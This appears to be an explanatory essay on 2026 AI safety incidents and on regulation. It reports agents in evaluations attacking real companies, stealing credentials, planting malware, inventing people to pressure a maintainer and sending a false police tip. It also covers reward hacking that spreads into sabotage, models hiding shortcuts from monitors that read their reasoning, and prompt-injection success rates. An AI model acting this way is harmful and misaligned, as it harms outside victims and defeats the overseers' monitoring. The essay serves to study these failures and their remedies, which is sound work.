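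OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left internet access available. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

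Anthropic had reached two victims by then, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Its *Incident Report*, dated 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models, in which staff counted 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

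Each organisation then changed how it runs tests, and the two developers also changed how they train models.

| | Changes to tests | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes; monitoring of the written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions |
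| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen; no internet by default; a check that each task has a solution | Repair of training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training |
| AISI | Internet access only where staff can justify it; live monitoring; a check that each task has a solution | None, since AISI does not train the models |

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI plans to extend the alignment work back to pretraining.

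### A faulty test or a faulty model

By Ross and Kendler's definition, the tests were a cause in all three cases, because changing them would have changed the outcome. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. At AISI, an agent without internet access could not have written to a maintainer. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and system prompt. Removing internet access and changing the software and system prompt are both deployment-level measures.

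But different models also behaved differently in the same tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have encouraged the agents to try other means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

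In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real systems as simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets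 evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. A prompt listing the permitted targets might therefore have prevented that incident, but I would not expect such a prompt to have stopped Mythos 5.

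The research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued it in most re-runs, so the real outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also ran several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All the models faced the same test, so the difference comes from the weights.

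On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, OpenAI's security staff blocked one of the routes the agents had used. They later rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. This persistence is what Link and Phelan expect of a fundamental cause. Some agents, however, read the messages, called the activity unethical and took no part.

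In all three cases, faulty tests gave the agents an opportunity to attack real systems. In OpenAI's case and in the incidents with Mythos 5, the agents' disposition to keep going strongly influenced whether they did so. For Opus 4.7, unclear instructions mattered more than this disposition.

### A false tip to the police

In September, Anthropic thought this kind of behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of which involved US federal, state and local government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

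Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a made-up tip about someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention forms. The website marked the tip as spam. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later.

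Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The tip is a poor example because no restriction stood in the way. It seems to have resulted from a gap in the instructions and Claude's failure to recognise that it should not practise on a murder inquiry. The cases involving the fee and the access token fit much better, and they suggest that Claude also works around restrictions outside hacking exercises. Anthropic has responded at the level of both the model and its deployment, by modifying its training and by turning off live internet access in all internal tests until it is confident in its monitoring.

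### How learning to cheat spreads

Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding success, which an automatic grader usually measures. Sometimes a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests. This is called reward hacking. If reward hacking taught a model only a few tricks for programming tasks, developers could remove them one by one.

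*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaves in other situations. The researchers continued training a pretrained model on text in which 1% of the documents were invented articles about ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that were vulnerable to those methods, including tasks from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

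The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though the researchers had not trained it to do either. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned. When they had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

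The researchers next gave the model ordinary alignment training on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have concluded the training had worked. More varied alignment training did better, which suggests the original training failed because its examples were too narrow.

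As another remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop. This may be because a model learns to ignore what people want more generally when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment that partly answers the objection that the researchers planted the knowledge of cheating and picked vulnerable tasks. The company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of its real training environments, all of which it had found to be open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. It also gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader.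 The model did not misbehave to that degree before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The retrained model seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, so its tendency to misbehave was broad but still depended on there being a score to win.

A normal training run would contain some flawed tasks, but not only flawed ones. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

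OpenAI found something similar in its records. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training rewarded them for it. Agents also sent each other forbidden messages more often. The problem extends beyond two companies' worst models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites an AISI study from July in which all five leading models tried to cheat on hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of the runs in which it cheated.

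These results make reward hacking a likely shared cause of the summer's incidents, though they do not establish it for each one. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a single one. Examples appeared in the training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and they should have if the tasks had been rewarding them. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which may be why the newer models do better.

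### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would therefore have overstated the improvement.

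The penalty targeted a sign of the problem and left at least part of the problem in place. It also made what remained harder to find, because many monitoring systems read a model's reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic also tries not to train on its models' reasoning, because it fears this would teach them to hide it, but found that it had accidentally trained on reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

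OpenAI already had a monitoring system of this kind but had not applied it to the tests in July. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and getting online, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know how much this mattered. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

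Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its three main incidents. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three. A new monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. The bias that misled the model therefore also misled the monitor, much as one jailbreak can defeat both a model's refusals and its classifier.

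In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Operators who rely on monitoring to make up for a model's bad disposition will therefore probably get less protection as models improve, unless they also limit what an agent can do.

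### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent can also do harm by following instructions from the wrong source. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Criminals exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. At AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant such instructions for other people's coding tools.

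Developers can train a model to ignore hidden instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attackers' success rates from July 2026.

| Model | One attempt | Within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Training evidently makes a large difference. An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol than with fifteen on Opus 5. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of fifteen would have succeeded against Sol about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others.

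Two per cent is still a lot when many people use the same model. If attackers make fifteen attempts on each of n agents, and the results are independent, then:

chance that at least one agent obeys = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

| Agents attacked | Expected to obey, at 2% | Chance of at least one, at 2% | Expected to obey, at 20% | Chance of at least one, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.2 | 20% |
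| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 2 | 89% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 200 | Almost 100% |

If the results were independent, attackers would have a better than even chance of at least one success against Opus 5 after trying 35 agents. But the agents share the same weights, so a page that fools one may fool many others. Attackers might therefore fail everywhere for weeks and then succeed in hundreds of places on the same day.

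Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage if it obeys an attacker. Suppose 1,000 companies have agents that read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices, and a criminal attacks them all. At the rates in the table, 200 agents would obey the criminal if the companies used Sol, and 20 would if they used Opus 5. If half of the companies let their agents pay only into accounts that an employee has approved, the criminal could redirect payments at about 100 companies with Sol, or 10 with Opus 5.

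The permission protects a single company better than training does. It stops the redirected payment whichever model the company uses and however many times the criminal tries, as long as the employee checks new accounts properly. The company and the developer can act independently, but training matters more for the developer because it also protects the 500 companies that set no such limit.

Permissions have to allow whatever the job requires, and an agent under someone else's control can misuse what they allow, for example by paying an approved supplier twice. They also depend on someone thinking of the right rule. Limiting Claude Haiku 4.5 to a list of approved actions that excluded submitting forms would have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia. OpenAI's agents were under a similar restriction but escaped through the one connection that the sandbox allowed.

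## Chatbots and users in distress

A chatbot can also harm the person using it, for example by agreeing with a delusion or responding badly when someone mentions suicide. Often there is no attacker, and the user may not notice that anything has gone wrong. The developer can change how the model talks to everyone, or try to find the users most at risk and give them extra protection.

Doctors have a similar choice in preventing disease. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished two strategies. In the high-risk strategy, doctors find and treat the people most likely to fall ill, for example by screening for high blood pressure and prescribing tablets. The population strategy reduces everyone's risk a little, for example by persuading food companies to use less salt.

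### Small risks shared by many people

Most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk, because there are so many of them. Rose gives the example of Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, but only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 in 1,000, but they had about half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all babies.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10,000 of them are much more vulnerable than the rest.

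| Group | Users | Risk of serious harm in a year | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Higher risk | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

If retraining the model cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, it protects 238 people. Extra safeguards for the higher-risk group can protect 200 at most, and only if the company finds every one of them and the safeguards never fail.

The answer depends on how concentrated the risk is. If the vulnerable users had a 20% risk instead of 2%, 2,000 of them would come to harm, and protecting half of those 2,000 would do more good than the retraining. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* makes the same point about disease, noting that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when many of the cases occur in the high-risk group. For dementia, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed people for 29 years in *How many future dementia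 cases would be missed* and found that most cases arose among those at normal risk. Nobody has established which pattern fits harm from chatbots.

The population strategy has a drawback that Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it, so people have little reason to welcome it. Even a rare side effect can outweigh such a small benefit. In one large trial, a drug that lowered cholesterol seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Rose was therefore more willing to presume a measure is safe if it removes something harmful than if it adds something new.

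Rose's distinction does not quite match the one between model-level and deployment-level measures.

| Measure | In the weights? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to flatter less and handle crises better | Yes | Everyone |
| Adding a line to the system prompt | No | Everyone |
| Sending sensitive conversations to a safer model | No | Users whose messages a program flags |
| Age checks and teenage settings | No | Users whom the company believes to be under 18 |
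| Alerts to parents | No | Teenagers who have linked a parent's account |
| Review by a person | No | Users whose conversations get to a reviewer |

Changing the model is always a population strategy, at least for the people who use that model. A deployment-level measure can follow either strategy.

### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that accidentally made it more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update increased a small risk of harm for everyone who used the model.

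OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. This is an example of the prevention paradox. Each user may enjoy a little extra flattery, so asking individual users which version they prefer is a poor way to discover that the flattery does harm overall.

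OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The deployment-level fix was faster, as it was with Claude Fable 5, but the model-level fix came only a day or two later because OpenAI could return to a better set of weights instead of training a new one, which would have taken longer.

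### Signs of crisis among a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of a crisis. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had also retrained the model with the help of more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the model's responses.

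| Sign | Share of users in a week | People | Good responses in OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% and 91% |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% and 97% |

Some people belong to more than one group. The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in crisis without it. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares have not changed, about 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

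OpenAI estimated that retraining reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations by 65% for the first two groups and by about 80% for the third. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found reductions of 39% to 52%. The two sets of figures do not conflict because they have different baselines. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, which makes any exact figure doubtful. The improvement is well supported, but all of these figures measure what the model wrote and none shows what happened to users.

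Newer tests support the same conclusion. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that investigates AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model variants from several developers in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes had trouble when it was less clear, such as when the user asked for fiction or role play about suicide. A novelist or a person in danger might make that request, so it resembles a dual-use request, except that the person at risk is the user.

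Earlier messages can help to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect warning signs across a long conversation. This improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can read in a later conversation. These improved safe responses by 39% in tests that spread the signs over several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

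The notes are outside the weights, but they are useful only because OpenAI also trained the model to respond to them. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with the notes and answers written without them. This is somewhat reassuring about side effects, although the flattering version of GPT-4o also did well in OpenAI's tests of user preference.

### Protections that have to find their users

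A high-risk strategy depends on identifying the right people, and Rose thought medicine was bad at this. In a British study of heart disease, the men at highest risk had both known risk factors and early signs of illness. They made up 2% of the men and suffered 12% of the heart attacks, but 78% of them did not have a heart attack within five years.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, uses this strategy. It consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and other features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. To detect teenagers who do not give their real age, a program uses signs such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some dangerous situations.

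The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that called for a referral.

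The measures that depend on identifying a user did worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. The institute receives some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it assesses, but says it alone decides what to publish.

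An alert reaches a parent only if several steps all succeed. Suppose 80% of teenagers have an account that OpenAI recognises as a teenager's, a quarter of those accounts are linked to a parent's, and the system detects half of the crises. Parents would hear about only 10% of crises (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). In the other 90%, help would depend on how the model responds and on whether people who know the teenager notice for themselves.

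Making the system more sensitive would produce more false alarms. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of the 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 11.3 million people, and only about one in eight of them would be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

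The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If the model only answers more gently and mentions a helpline, a mistake does the user very little harm, so the detector can be sensitive. A mistaken message to a parent could do real damage to a family. Human reviewers also cannot check on 11 million people a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives. A company therefore has good reason to let the model handle most cases and send only the clearest and most urgent ones to people.

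### The same answer for different people

An answer that suits most users may be dangerous for a few. Suppose two people ask how to lose weight quickly, and one has an eating disorder. A model with no information about either person will probably give both similar advice.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, six on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, a chronic illness and little contact with other people. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first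 without the user's profile and then with it.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| Medium, money questions | 5 | About the same |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The answers themselves were identical, so an evaluator who pictures an average user will miss the danger to the most vulnerable.

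Kempermann and colleagues next tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point lower than an evaluator without the profile would give. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, which suggests that people have a fairly good idea of what an adviser needs to know.

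The exact scores depend on o3's judgement, which the researchers did not check against human experts. They also tested single questions about health and money, not conversations with people in crisis. Still, the pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects.

As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails, the model lacks a fact that is missing from the request, here the user's vulnerability. But a user who wants good advice has no reason to hide it, and a developer can train the model to ask. The developer can also train the model to write every answer with a vulnerable reader in mind. This would protect people who reveal nothing, but the advice would be more cautious than most users need. The second experiment suggests that information alone may not be enough. Either five facts were too few, or the models did not use them well.

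### What it costs to tell a chatbot more

To get the best advice, users would have to tell a company about their illnesses, debts and state of mind, and some already do. Parikh and colleagues note that in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and data from wearable devices.

OpenAI's safety summaries are a more modest approach. They cover only serious safety concerns, and the company keeps them for a limited time. But a summary may record that someone has considered suicide, and that person may not have expected one conversation to affect another. The summaries can also be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluation, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

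Collecting more information could also discourage people from asking for help. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may alert a parent might say nothing, or open an account that no parent can see. More information about a user does not always make a model's responses safer, either. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsened the effects of sycophancy.

Training the model to be less sycophantic requires no personal data from the user. That is a good reason to choose the population measure first when it would prevent about as much harm as a high-risk measure.

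### How to find out whether people are better off

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have improved or worsened the population's mental health. Parikh and colleagues report that no nationally representative survey links people's use of AI to their health. Companies have detailed records, but only of their own users, so researchers cannot compare those users with people who do not use the product. Laboratory experiments usually involve a single task over a short period, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying diet by measuring one meal.

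To test whether regular chatbot use causes depression in teenagers, researchers could recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and phone data, and count how many became depressed. They would have to allow for differences in family income, friendships, social media use and earlier mental health. Even then, teenagers who were becoming depressed might turn to chatbots for support, which could make the chatbots look like the cause. The effect may also depend on what chatbot use replaces, since losing an hour with friends may matter more than losing an hour of television. The chatbot would probably also change during the study.

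Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because smoking could not explain why one person got it and another did not. Similarly, if nearly all teenagers talk to the same few models, comparing teenagers with one another may show which of them are vulnerable but not how the models affect them all.

Researchers can get around this by studying changes to the models. When a company alters its safeguards, they can compare people's health before and after, or compare those who got the change early with those who got it late. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would be hard to study this way, because it reached everyone within two days and was gone within about five. ChatGPT for Teens is more promising, since OpenAI introduced it gradually. The Youth AI Safety Institute treated the launch as a natural experiment,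 but measured the chatbot's answers, not teenagers' health. To study health, researchers would need to know which accounts changed and when, and only OpenAI has that information. Parikh and colleagues want governments to make AI companies share such data.

### Eight states and OpenAI's answer

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had filed the first state lawsuit against the company in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced people's delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violent attacks.

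AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) adds that the states allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. If so, OpenAI was collecting information that could make ChatGPT's answers safer while weakening parents' oversight, a protection outside the chatbot.

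OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", though no system can be perfect. It mentioned parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections in the model for younger users. All the incidents in the lawsuits may predate ChatGPT for Teens, but the states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's results give some support to that doubt.

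The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. The average could also be this low even if a small group talked to the chatbot for hours. But the individual tragedies in a lawsuit cannot establish how common such harm is, or how many of the people would have come to harm anyway.

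OpenAI wants states to adopt rules for the whole industry instead of for one company. That would suit OpenAI because its competitors would bear the same costs, but it would also reduce switching to less strict chatbots. If only ChatGPT became stricter, a teenager who disliked the change could open another chatbot within a minute.

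## Laws on models and laws on uses

OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, but that doesn't settle what should trigger them. A law can impose duties on a model, for example because of the computing power used to train it, or on a use, such as deciding who gets a job.

Whether a law applies to models or to uses is a separate question from whether a safety measure changes the model or its deployment. A developer may comply with a law on models by adding a classifier without changing the weights, and a law on hiring may lead a developer to retrain its model. What triggers a law determines who has to act and when, but often leaves them free to decide what to change.

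### One hiring tool in the European Union

The EU's AI Act began as a law on uses of AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU then rushed to modify it to cover generative models. As a result, the Act now contains rules on both uses and models.

Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The Act places duties on the chain, the software company and the model's developer.

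Since 2 August 2025, the developer has had to document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then also test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, was due to begin full enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

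Analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications are all high-risk uses under the Act (Euronews, 2025). The rules for such uses cover areas such as risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*). They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

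| Business | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation; tests and protections if the model poses a systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Software company | Telling applicants that they are talking to a machine, if the tool interviews them | 2 August 2026 |
| Software company | Managing risks, checking data, designing the tool so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
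| Supermarket chain | Having a competent person oversee the tool, telling applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply with the EU AI Act. The amendment also banned some further uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Suppose the tool marks down applicants with a gap of several years in their work history, and so rejects many mothers. The developer's tests would probably miss this, because they focus on dangers such as large-scale attacks and loss of control. The software company could find it by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap, and could fix it by removing dates before the model reads them. That would help this tool's applicants, but other tools built on the same model might have the same fault, and retraining the model could correct them all.

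Until December 2027, the high-risk rules do not require the software company to look for patterns of discrimination. Discrimination law still applies, but an applicant sees only their own rejection and can't easily detect a pattern.

Nobody knows yet whether the high-risk rules will make hiring fairer, because the rules have not taken effect. The delay gives researchers about a year to measure how hiring tools treat applicants before then. They could later compare employers inside and outside the EU, much as Alpert and colleagues compared American states to study OxyContin.

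### California's law and three bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its duties depend on the model and its developer, regardless of how customers use the model. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not give California the power to block a model.

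An earlier bill, SB 1047, placed more weight on liability and met strong opposition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how several states then shifted towards transparency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. Lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later.

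It will be hard to tell whether SB 53 itself prevents harm. A reporting law can increase the number of known incidents even as the true number falls. Comparing California with other states won't help much, because a developer that makes its model safer for Californians usually makes it safer for everyone.

SB 53 would do little for the rejected mothers. A California Assembly committee document separates frontier models from "automated decision systems", which are relatively simple tools that make predictions in areas such as employment. But a hiring tool built on a frontier model belongs to both.

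*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a federal law, none of which had passed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER's thresholds and powers in the table come from the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

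| Law or bill | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | What the government can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | The developer; the largest must also retain a licensed evaluator | Development, release or internal use, if a catastrophe may be imminent |
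| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | The developer, with checks by independent evaluators | Any release it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act | The planned release or internal use of a frontier model | The developer, with government evaluators inside the company | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

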